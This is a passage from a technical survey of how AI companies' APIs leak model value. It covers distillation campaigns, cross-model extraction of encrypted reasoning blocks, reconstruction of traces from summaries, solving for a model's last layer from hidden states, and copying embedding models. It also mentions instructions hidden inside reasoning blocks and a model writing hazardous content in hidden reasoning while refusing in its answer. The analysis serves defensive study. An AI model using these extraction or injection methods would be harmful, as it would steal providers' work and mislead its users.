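The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers. DeepSeek used some of Claude's grades as a reward signal to score its own model's attempts during training. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

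In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its conclusions. Any business could have sent this prompt. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The US agencies' advisory of September 2026 supports the general accusation against Moonshot, though it concerns a later model.

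How much the data helped is less clear. Anthropic claims that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gives no measurement and makes the claim while arguing for export controls on chips. The amount of data also gives good reason for doubt. If DeepSeek's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 150 million tokens, while companies train large models on trillions. At that average, all 16 million exchanges would total only about 16 billion.

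But volume is a poor guide to value, because a copier can choose examples of the skills its model lacks. The 2,000 maths solutions made a large difference to a small model on one kind of task. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says the company's own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, although it gives no figures. A modest amount of data could plausibly improve a model's coding a lot while accounting for little of its general ability. Only a model's developer could measure the effect, by training the model with and without the Claude data.

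The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, about nine times the total it reported in February. It also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A copier can therefore obtain a model's answers without querying the model.

### Subliminal learning

Text can also carry information that no reader would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model fine-tuned on the numbers alone sometimes picks up the obsession, and may start an answer with "Purrfect!"

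Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model. It appeared when the teacher and student shared a base model, and generally did not appear when their base models differed.

This condition suggests how the effect works. In a neural network, the same weights influence many different outputs. One weight might, for example, affect both the choice of digits and the word "cat". If the teacher's digits shift slightly, a student with the same starting weights can imitate the shift by adjusting that weight, which also makes "cat" more likely. In a student with different starting weights, the digits and the word "cat" probably aren't linked in this way. The numbers therefore carry a signal that depends on the model's particular weights, and filtering out every mention of cats would not remove it.

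The cat experiment doesn't show that a student can learn a secret stored in the teacher's weights, because the trait comes from an instruction. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, the usual method for training an adapter. If that is right, the effect is less general than it first appeared. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

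An outsider who distils Claude into an unrelated model starts from different weights, so the student would probably not pick up such signals. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes an open model and sells access to the result, because anyone can download the same starting weights and train a student from them.

### What a text-only policy protects

Text-only policies arguably protect the weights but not what makes them valuable. The campaigns of February 2026 strongly support this view. Claude's API offered no log-probabilities or logit bias, so the copiers worked from text, and they still found it worth running thousands of accounts to collect.

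The argument leaves out some of the weights' value. Someone who stole them would have the whole model immediately, including abilities that no copier had thought to ask about. A copier needs its own base model and computing power, and gets mainly the abilities its prompts cover. The copy also falls behind when the original improves. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

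A company worried about copying would therefore gain more by limiting how many answers one organisation can collect across all its accounts than by removing capped log-probabilities. To enforce such a limit, the company would have to check who its customers are.

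## Hidden reasoning: summaries and encrypted blocks

A company that releases only text must still decide whether to include the model's reasoning trace. A model samples its reasoning trace from logits just as it does its answer, so a token of reasoning can carry no more bits about the weights than a token of an answer. Providers withhold the trace mainly because it is unusually good training material. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the trace shows a student model the steps that lead to it. The Frontier Model Forum counts copying from reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of distillation.

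Providers haven't always hidden their models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries. Google also showed customers Gemini's reasoning before hiding it. An Interconnects newsletter writer infers that Google probably hid it for fear of distillation.

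### What customers receive instead

Customers can get a summary to read and an encrypted block to send back.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page for developers, explains that a separate model writes the summary, and that the model doing the reasoning never sees it. In its example, a customer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary names Euclid's algorithm, lists three divisions and ends with 21. On most recent Claude models, the API leaves out the summary unless the customer asks for it. The main benefit is that the answer starts to arrive sooner. Leaving it out does little to stop someone trying to copy the model, who can turn the summary on by changing one setting. Customers pay for the hidden tokens whether or not they request the summary.

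The encrypted block carries the model's reasoning from one request to the next without letting the customer read it. For example, if a customer asks an agent to fix a bug, the model reasons about the cause and asks the customer's software to run a test. When the result arrives, the model would have to work out its plan again without its earlier reasoning. But the server doesn't store the conversation between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation each time. The provider therefore encrypts the reasoning with a key that it keeps, gives the block to the customer, and decrypts it when the customer's software sends it back.

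According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026), this design means that providers don't have to store reasoning for every open conversation and competitors can't simply collect the traces. The block also carries a check value that exposes tampering, so a customer can't rewrite the reasoning to steer the model.

Hiding the reasoning also has a safety purpose. Panfilov and colleagues found cases in which a model refused a harmful request in its answer after writing hazardous information in its hidden reasoning.

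### When an encrypted block is safe to release

Under delimited release, an encrypted block counts as a full release of the reasoning, which is too strict when the customer has no way to decrypt it. A more useful rule allows a company to release encrypted data if the customer has no access to anything that will decrypt it.

This rule is harder for a model server to follow than for a backup company, which can keep the key away from the encrypted files it stores. The server needs the key because the customer sends the encrypted block back for it to decrypt and pass to a model.

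Write r for the hidden reasoning and h for the conversation that the customer sends along with the block. The server decrypts the block and returns

S(θ, h, r)

where θ is the weights of the model that reads it. The customer doesn't know r or the key, but chooses h and may also choose the model. The reasoning therefore stays secret only if there is no conversation the customer can send, and no model they can send it to, that makes the server write r in its output. This depends on how the models behave. An unbreakable cipher would not help, because the customer never needs to break it.

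As with logit bias, the danger comes from the customer's control over a release that looks harmless on its own. A provider can reduce that control by restricting which conversations and models a block can be used with.

### Blocks that worked in other conversations

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that providers had placed few restrictions on where encrypted blocks could be used. In their tests, the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted blocks outside the conversation that had produced them. Green had already shown that customers could move blocks between conversations. Panfilov and colleagues found that blocks also worked for other users and, in many cases, with other models from the same provider.

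This mattered because companies train their most capable models to refuse to disclose their reasoning, but their cheaper models often have weaker training against it. If a cheaper model could read a stronger model's block, an attacker could get the contents from the cheaper model without having to persuade the stronger one to reveal anything.

The team tested this in July 2026 and found that the extent of the problem varied by provider. Google's models could all read one another's blocks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from one another and from earlier generations, but the earlier models could not read blocks from GPT-5.6. Anthropic's models could read one another's blocks, except those from Claude Fable 5, which only Claude Fable 5 could read.

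The team inferred from these results that each provider used one key for all its blocks. No provider had published a detailed description of its encryption. Using one key lets a customer switch models in the middle of a task, or lets the provider redirect a request to another model, without losing the reasoning so far.

It also shows the limits of the check value, which let the server confirm that the provider had made a block and that nobody had altered it, but not that the block belonged to the current conversation. In Sabelfeld and Sands's terms, this is a failure of "where". Anthropic, for example, meant the reasoning to leave the server in readable form only through the model that writes summaries, but it could also leave through other models.

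The researchers had no original reasoning to compare with the extracted text. To check that the text wasn't a plausible invention, they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens that the API reported for billing. On 120 programming problems, the two were usually close. A matching length doesn't prove that the words match, but the extracted text was also more detailed than the official summaries, and sometimes contained passwords or personal details that the visible input did not. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that most of the reasoning was extracted nearly intact.

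### The campaign of July 2026

Other people were already exploiting the weakness. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, describes the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September. The company first noticed a low level of activity on July 1. Activity grew until July 24 and 25, when the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation.

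The operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another, where they got the model to write it out in plain text. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, after the campaign had ended.

At the July peak, each user sent an average of only four prompts, too few to trigger a per-account limit. The published figures cover the number of prompts and users, but not how much reasoning the operators obtained.

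OpenAI says people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it isn't sure all of it was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give more details, citing security. Anthropic had also accused Moonshot in February of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. That makes the new accusation more plausible, but both accusers compete with Moonshot.

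### Tying a block to its conversation

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its controls on new ones and fixed the flaw that let customers move reasoning between conversations. Anthropic made a similar fix and describes it in more detail.

Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that some Claude models now check the conversation sent back with a reasoning block. The standing instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages must be the same as when the model produced the reasoning. If they differ, the API returns an error. A developer can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

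On some models, Anthropic also allows only the account that created a block, or a linked account in the same organisation, to have Claude read it. This makes it harder for copiers to carry their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It also protects customers who publish their logs.

| Model | Conversation must match | Block tied to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | for all API accounts | yes |
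| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | for accounts created since August 31, 2026 | yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | for accounts created since August 31, 2026 | no |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. An attacker with an older account therefore faces fewer restrictions on four of these six models.

The third restriction limits which models can read which blocks. Anthropic's developer documentation lists the permitted combinations on a page also titled *Preserved thinking*. Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and their predecessors can read only one another's blocks, so nobody can use them to read a newer model's reasoning. But every Claude model can still read the older models' blocks, so the repair mainly protects the newest models, whose reasoning someone copying a model presumably wants most.

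Even with a perfect check, a customer could still try to extract the reasoning through the next message. The check stops customers from changing what came before a block, but they must be able to add a message after it to continue the conversation. In the notation above, h must begin with the original conversation but can continue however the customer likes. The provider has to rely on the model's training and on filters to prevent extraction. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

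OpenAI has added comparable measures. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company's API drops the reasoning that follows any message the customer edits. A filter also inspects the text the model sends to tools, such as a request for the customer's software to run a search or a program. That text could contain reasoning that never appears in the answer.

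These measures make some legitimate work harder. Developers often shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, or change the available tools halfway through a task. Both now break the required match between a reasoning block and the conversation before it. Anthropic offers its own versions of both features. A developer who deletes a password from a conversation must also delete every reasoning block after the password first appeared.

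Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and that customers may have to pay for blocked requests even though they get no answer. At that rate, a business that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 wrongly flagged.

### How well the repairs work

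Anthropic and OpenAI have both published large improvements, but they measured different things.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. This measure is useful because it concerns real attackers, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If a distiller switched to a method that Anthropic doesn't recognise, the count would fall as if the safeguards had worked.

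OpenAI attacked its own models, recorded how often the attacks succeeded, and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. One test tried to extract reasoning that the model had written for earlier prompts. O'Shei reports that it succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

In another test, on reasoning about the current request, the extraction success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These figures come from DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief that also reports that OpenAI used six attack models.

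The remaining percentages are small, but a copier can send many prompts. OpenAI saw 16,000 at the July peak. At the success rates for earlier reasoning, that many prompts would have produced about 8,640 traces from GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra. At the rates for current requests, they would have produced about 3,660 before the improvements and 144 after them. Either reduction would make a campaign of that size nearly useless.

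These rates apply only to the attacks OpenAI tried. DoNews lists adversarial training, in which a company trains a model to resist attacks, among the new defences. A model trained this way may do much better against familiar attacks than against new ones, and OpenAI described the method used in July as new. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after it had stopped the July campaign, yet more than half of the test attacks on earlier reasoning still worked.

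### Whether withholding the trace slows a copier

Providers hide the full trace on the assumption that a copier would gain a lot from it. OpenAI has tested that assumption by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks, some with exact traces and others with high-level summaries. O'Shei reports that the students trained on exact traces performed better, even after a light round of reinforcement learning.

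Reinforcement learning is a second kind of training. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a serious copier would use reinforcement learning after distillation, and that most tests of defences, including one by Anthropic, stop too early because they measure students immediately after distillation.

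In one set of experiments on maths problems, reinforcement learning alone almost always produced better models than distillation alone, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. Distillation helps because it increases the number of problems the student solves at least occasionally, which provides more correct solutions to reward during reinforcement learning.

Suppose a student model solves a certain problem once in 5,000 attempts, and training allows 64 attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 1%, so the student will probably learn nothing from the problem. If distillation raises the success rate to one in 50, that chance rises to about 73%. The student still fails nearly every time, but it now succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

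If this is the main benefit of distillation, the copied reasoning needn't be very good. Javaheri and colleagues tested an attack that uses only summaries and final answers. They asked a weak model to write a full trace connecting each summary to its answer, then trained a student on these reconstructions. An earlier attack, trace inversion, used a model specially trained to expand summaries, but here an ordinary model was enough.

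They first tested the attack on an open teacher, whose real traces they could compare with the reconstructions as training material. After reinforcement learning, Llama students with 3 billion weights improved by similar amounts whether they had learned from reconstructed traces or real ones. They also applied the attack to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using only the summaries and answers that the APIs return. They conclude that the attack improves a student's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the hidden traces.

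The reconstructed traces may differ a lot from the hidden ones. Many traces could lead to the same summary, so a customer who reads the summary can't tell which one the model wrote. A declassification policy based only on what an observer can distinguish would therefore count most of the trace as protected. But someone trying to copy the model can use any trace that teaches the same skill, even if it differs from the original.

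A provider could drop the summary altogether, but the answer to a hard problem often contains much of the reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof. If the model left out steps to frustrate copiers, the proof would be of little use.

OpenAI's result and that of Javaheri and colleagues support different conclusions, but they don't contradict each other. OpenAI used coding and security tasks and only light reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues used maths problems, and their student models had no more than 3 billion weights because they lacked the computing power to put larger ones through both kinds of training. Neither experiment resembles what a large company would do with a leading model. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that its restrictions are worthwhile.

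Withholding the trace probably helps most against copiers who can't afford much reinforcement learning, the most expensive stage of training after the initial one. It should also help on tasks where no program can check the answer, because reinforcement learning that relies on such checks can't make up for a poor start there. It may achieve very little against a well-funded laboratory that wants a model good at maths.

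### Changing traces to spoil them for training

A provider could also release a trace but alter it so that a student model learns badly from it. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes which tokens the teacher chooses so that the text still reads as reasoning, but training on it makes a student worse at some chosen task. The provider could then show customers the whole altered trace.

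The same changes also harm the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues tested the method at three strengths, with a small Qwen model as the teacher and an even smaller one as the student.

| Strength | Fall in the teacher's performance | Effect on the student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | almost none |
| Mild | 30% | almost none |
| High | 86% | still clearly worse |

The drops are relative, so a teacher that used to solve 80 of 100 problems would solve 72 at the low setting. Javaheri and colleagues think even this drop would be too large for a commercial product.

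Immediately after distillation, the method seemed to work, because students trained on the altered traces did worse than those trained on normal ones. Reinforcement learning then removed nearly all of the difference at the low and mild settings. Those students ended up better than one that had skipped distillation, so the altered traces were still worth collecting. The high setting did lasting damage, but only because the teacher had become so bad.

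This is one method tested on very small models, and a better one may exist. Javaheri and colleagues think defences that consider many answers together could work better than changing each answer separately. Any such defence would still have to harm student models more than it harms paying customers, who read the same text.

### What customers lose

O'Shei objects to the whole policy because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to find out why an agent did something. An agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and a customer who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes a file or sends a message. O'Shei admits that a reasoning trace isn't always a reliable account of what the model is doing, but considers it useful as a warning anyway.

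The encrypted blocks also create a problem because customers store and send back text that they can't inspect. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 blocks from public code repositories, where developers had shared logs of their work with AI agents. From these blocks, they recovered 182 passwords, keys and other credentials, and 367 pieces of personal information. Some developers had tried to remove private details from the logs before publishing them, but couldn't see that the encrypted blocks still contained those details. The team also showed that an attacker could hide instructions to an agent inside a block, where the agent's user would not notice them.

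Limiting blocks to one account reduces these dangers but doesn't let customers read the reasoning. Summaries partly meet that need, and Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas. But a customer investigating a mistake may need a detail that the summary omits, and can't check the summary against the original. Anthropic is also testing short progress updates, which some models write between tool calls.

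## Embeddings: releasing the model's internal numbers

An embedding endpoint turns each text into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Anthropic's developer guide *Embeddings* gives an example with six short documents on subjects such as photosynthesis, rivers and an Apple conference call. The customer embeds the documents and the question "When is Apple's conference call scheduled?", then takes the dot product of the question's vector with each document's vector by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The document about the call has the highest dot product.

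A company can produce these vectors by training a separate model or by returning the hidden states of the model that generates its answers. Returning hidden states would avoid the extra training but would reveal much more about the weights of the model that produced them.

### What providers offer in 2026

The main providers other than Anthropic sell separate embedding models. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* gives a default length of 3,072 numbers for text-embedding-3-large. OpenAI released that model in January 2024 and still lists it as its most capable for embeddings. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* gives lengths from 128 to 3,072, and Cohere's *Announcing Embed Multimodal v4* gives lengths from 256 to 1,536. Anthropic has no embedding model and points customers to other companies, such as Voyage AI.

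A company's embedding model can be more or less separate from its text model. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) describes Google's model as "built on the Gemini architecture", but two models can share an architecture without sharing weights. If a company initialized its embedding model with its text model's weights and trained it only a little further, however, the vectors might resemble the text model's hidden states.

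### Solving for the last layer

The 2024 attack recovered the last layer W only up to an unknown d × d matrix G, because the attackers could work out the logits but not the hidden states. If an API returned both, attackers could recover W without that uncertainty.

In the toy model, prompts 1 and 2 have the hidden states (1, 1) and (2, 1), and the logits of "yes" are 2 and 3. If the row for "yes" is (a, b), then

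a + b = 2
2a + b = 3

so a = 1 and b = 1. The logits of "no", 1 and 2, give (1, 0) in the same way, and those of "maybe", 0 and 1, give (1, −1). For a model of any size, the attacker puts d hidden states side by side in a matrix H and the matching logits in a matrix Z. Since Z = W H, the last layer is W = Z H⁻¹. This works as long as none of the d hidden states is a mixture of the others.

Log-probabilities reveal only the gaps between logits. For both prompts, the logit for "no" is 1 below the logit for "yes", and the logit for "maybe" is 2 below it. The "no" and "maybe" rows therefore differ from the "yes" row by (0, −1) and (0, −2). The attacker can set the "yes" row to (0, 0) and use (0, −1) and (0, −2) for the other two. The true layer has (1, 1) added to every row, which the attacker cannot discover. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language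 Models*, prove that adding the same vector to every row never changes the log-probabilities. For LLaMA 7B, the unknown part would shrink from about 17 million numbers to 4,096, which have no effect on the output.

Embedding APIs often rescale vectors to length 1, so the attacker doesn't know their original lengths. Suppose two hidden states are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both about 1.414 long. The API returns (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). The logits of "yes" are 2 and 0, so the attacker gets the row (1.414, 1.414) instead of the true row (1, 1). Every other row is too large by the same factor of 1.414, and the recovered layer still gives the right logits for rescaled vectors. If the hidden states had different lengths, the attacker could generally work out the ratios between those lengths with one extra prompt.

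Releasing hidden states would also undo much of the protection that a capped list provides. A new prompt would no longer add unknown numbers, so all 19 equations from a list of twenty log-probabilities would help determine W. Recovering a last layer with 100,000 rows of 4,096 numbers would take at least 22 million lists, about as many queries as recovering ada's. Rare tokens seldom reach the top twenty, but a customer could ask the model to repeat them. Even sampled text could be enough, since estimating a last layer from known hidden states and sampled tokens is softmax regression, a standard statistical problem.

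Releasing hidden states does less extra damage if the API already returns full lists of log-probabilities, because each list reveals the hidden state multiplied by an unknown matrix, as *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) also proves. A company that returns only text or short lists would therefore reveal more by adding hidden states.

### A test on models with a public encoder

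Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the method on text classifiers. Each consisted of BERT, a public model that turns text into vectors, and a private last layer that turned the vectors into labels. The attacker could run BERT locally and compute the vectors without an embedding API.

When the company had trained only the last layer, the attack used 1,536 queries, twice the length of BERT's vectors, to make a copy that gave the same label as the original on every test input. The queries could be ordinary sentences of the kind the classifier was built for, so a provider would have trouble spotting them.

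The attack did worse when the company had also fine-tuned BERT, because the attacker's vectors were then only approximately right. When classifying sentences as positive or negative, the copy's agreement with the original was 10% below that of the best distillation attack, though the attack needed only 1,821 queries instead of 67,349. The attack performed poorly on a harder task, judging how two sentences relate. Distilling a copy first and then solving for the last layer with the copy's vectors gave better results.

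These classifiers had only two or three labels, so their last layers were tiny compared with a language model's. The experiment still suggests that an embedding model derived from a text model through substantial further training would reveal little about the text model's last layer.

### Copying an embedding model for under $300

Serving embeddings from a separate model protects the text model, but people can still copy the embedding model. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They bought vectors for about 9 million search queries and web passages, then trained BERT models to produce vectors pointing in the same directions. The vectors cost about $88 from OpenAI, which still charges the same price, and about $68 from Cohere. Renting a GPU to train the larger copy cost about $198.

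They scored the copies out of 100, based on how high the relevant documents ranked in the first ten search results.

| Test | Cohere's model | Copy | OpenAI's model | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages like the training data | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| 17 other collections | 52.8 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 46.7 |

On unfamiliar material, each copy scored about 89% as high as the original. The Cohere copy's score rose to 51.9 when it embedded only the queries and searched documents that Cohere's model had embedded. A customer could therefore pay once to embed a collection and then search it without paying again.

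Voyage AI deliberately gives customers a similar option. Anthropic's guide lists voyage-4-nano as a free download, and Voyage AI's *Text Embeddings* describes all voyage-4 series vectors as compatible with one another.

Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. A smaller copy trained on only 100,000 examples, whose vectors cost about a dollar, scored 67.5 on the web passages, against 59.4 for a copy of OpenAI's model. Cohere had published a BERT tokenizer for its model, so Tamber and colleagues suspect that the model was built from BERT, as theirs was. They advise companies to start from a model that outsiders cannot guess, and to avoid publishing clues to which one they used. Cohere had also published vectors for the whole collection of passages used in training, so a copier could have avoided paying for those.

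Earlier, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues copied sentence encoders using as few as one query for every 40 examples the originals were trained on (*Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, 2023). Tamber and colleagues object that this work assumed the attacker knew the original's design and training data. Their own attack made no such assumption, so it is better evidence about commercial APIs.

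Embeddings are good training material because each one contains thousands of precise numbers. *Can't Steal?* (2022), a study of image models, also found that models returning vectors are easier to copy than classifiers, which return less informative labels or probabilities. However, Tamber and colleagues did not learn any of OpenAI's or Cohere's weights.

### Noise, penalties and watermarks

Adding noise to the vectors to prevent copying has not worked well. *StolenEncoder* (2022) adapted three defences that alter a model's outputs and found them insufficient against its own attack on image encoders. *BESA* (2025) presents an attack designed to recover the original vectors from altered ones. Heavier noise would eventually spoil a copy, along with the search results that customers pay for.

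*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) tries to penalise only copiers. Data for one ordinary task usually produces vectors in a small region of the embedding space, whereas a copier wants vectors from all over it. B4B therefore estimates how much of the space each user has covered and penalises them according to that coverage. But some honest customers also cover much of the space. A search company, for example, would embed passages from all kinds of web pages, which is also what Tamber and colleagues trained on. A copier can also divide the queries among several accounts so that each one covers less.

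A watermark is a hidden signal that the provider adds to its vectors. A copy trained on them learns the signal, so the provider can test a suspected copy for it. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) requires a watermark to leave the vectors useful, survive attempts at removal and rarely flag a model that isn't a copy. Rotating all the copy's vectors can be enough to remove a watermark, since it leaves search results unchanged but disrupts a direct comparison with the original. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) addresses rotation. A watermark provides evidence for a dispute after somebody has copied the model, but even a perfect one doesn't reduce what the vectors reveal.

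### Recovering text and translating vectors

The risk to the embedded text is separate from the risk to the weights, though people often confuse the two. Vec2Text, a 2023 method, reconstructs texts from their vectors and works on models such as OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recovered 96% of texts exactly from last-layer hidden states in its high-accuracy setting, though the attacker needed access to the model itself. The paper recommends treating hidden states as being as sensitive as the original text.

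The attacker considered here learns nothing by recovering a text from its embedding, because a customer who embeds a text already knows what it says. Recovery endangers customers whose stored vectors reach somebody else. The company's weights may remain secret even if every text is recovered.

However, copying a model can make such attacks easier. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) trains a substitute for the embedding model and uses it to recover text, with results up to 40–50% better than a standard attack.

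Another method, vec2vec (2025), translates vectors from one embedding model into the corresponding vectors of another, without needing any texts that both models have embedded. Someone with a leaked database of vectors could use it to convert them into ones they know how to analyse. The translator takes vectors as input, so it cannot embed new text or replace either model, and it doesn't reveal their weights.

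### Rounding, shortening and rotating

A company that wanted to release hidden states could alter them first. Embedding providers already offer rounded and shortened vectors, mainly to save storage. The table shows what each change would do for a text model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

| Change | What customers keep | What stays hidden about the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Round each number to 8 bits | Search and classification, with slightly less accuracy | Little, because the errors average out |
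| Keep only the sign of each number | Rougher search | The size of each number |
| Return only the first 256 numbers | Search, if the model was trained for this | Most of the matrix G |
| Apply one secret rotation | All uses based on similarity | Only the rotation |

Voyage AI's customers can get embeddings as 8-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the usual space, or as single bits, which take 1/32. With single bits, every positive number becomes 1, so 0.0003 and 0.0399 can't be told apart. Rounding to 8 bits makes each equation for the last layer slightly wrong, but an attacker can use more than d prompts and find the layer that best fits the resulting equations. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did this to handle ordinary rounding errors.

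Single bits are harder to exploit, but an attacker who also had full log-probabilities could still learn from them, because the log-probabilities give the hidden state mixed by G. Each bit then shows whether the product of one row of G and the mixed state is positive. Enough prompts would reveal the direction of every row, though not its length.

Shortened vectors work well when a company has trained its model to produce them. OpenAI's model puts the most useful information in the first numbers, so a vector cut from 3,072 numbers to 256 still outperforms the full 1,536 from text-embedding-ada-002 on a standard benchmark. An ordinary hidden state has no such order, so cutting it would probably harm search more. Cutting it would also reveal less, because even a customer with full log-probabilities could determine only 256 rows of G, about 6% of the matrix, from the first 256 of 4,096 numbers.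 The company would have to choose which numbers to return, since a customer who could pick any 256 would need only 16 requests to see them all.

A secret rotation preserves every length and dot product, so searches return the same results. If the toy server turns each hidden state by 90 degrees, the states (1, 1) and (2, 1) become (−1, 1) and (−1, 2), and their dot product is still 3. Solving for the last layer now gives the rows (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are the original rows turned by the same 90 degrees.

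The rotation hides very little of value. Carlini and colleagues proved that the earlier layers can compensate for a rotation, so a thief who obtained the other layers in matching form could use the rotated layer just as well. Rotated hidden states would also make a model's ellipse signature easy to forge. Rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged, so outsiders could work out the ellipse by solving linear equations, without the huge computation that forgery now requires.

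Rotating a separate embedding model's vectors does not stop copying, since a student model can learn the rotated vectors just as easily. A different rotation for each account would prevent copiers from pooling their vectors directly, but they could embed the same few thousand texts through two accounts and solve for the rotation that connects them. Honest customers would have to do the same to compare vectors from different accounts.

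## Fine-tuned variants: from hosted copies to downloadable weights

A fine-tuning service lets customers change the model they query. A law firm might upload a few hundred contracts with good summaries to get a variant that summarises contracts in the same style.

Companies often make such variants with an adapter. Training leaves a weight matrix W as it is and fits two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the company adds to W:

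W′ = W + BA

If B has r columns and A has r rows, the change has rank at most r. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter for it with r = 16 contains about 131,000. The company can store the adapter separately or merge it by adding the change to the original matrix.

| Release | What the company computes from the base weights | What the recipient can do with it |
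|---|---|---|
| Answers from a hosted variant | Text or log-probabilities from the base plus the adapter | Query the variant |
| Training feedback | The average log-probability of the training text at each step | See whether the training is working |
| Adapter file | B and A, fitted to the base by training | Very little without the base |
| The variant's full weights | W + BA, plus exact copies of all layers that training left alone | Run the model and retrain it |

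### What providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The last customers will lose the ability to train new variants on January 6, 2027, and existing variants of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14. According to OpenAI's *Jobs*, a reference page for the service, customers receive a name to use when querying the variant, names for copies saved during training, and files of results, but not the weights.

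Google still offers several kinds of fine-tuning for its Gemini models. Customers get an endpoint, an address for querying the variant. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* says that this method uses adapters and that queries to variants of Gemini 3 and later models cost 1.5 times the base price. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* lists adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for training on human preferences.

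As of April 2026, Anthropic did not offer fine-tuning through its own API, though it invited interested customers to ask in its documentation. Amazon had earlier let customers of its Bedrock service fine-tune one small Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku (AWS, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). Anthropic retired that model in April 2026, according to the third-party tracking page *Claude Haiku 3*.

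Amazon gives customers of its own Nova models more influence over training through Nova Forge, a service that lets them add data before the base model is finished. ITPro's *Want to build your own frontier AI model?* reports that customers then run the resulting model on Bedrock like any other. Info-Tech Research Group notes that AWS's documentation describes no way to export the weights.

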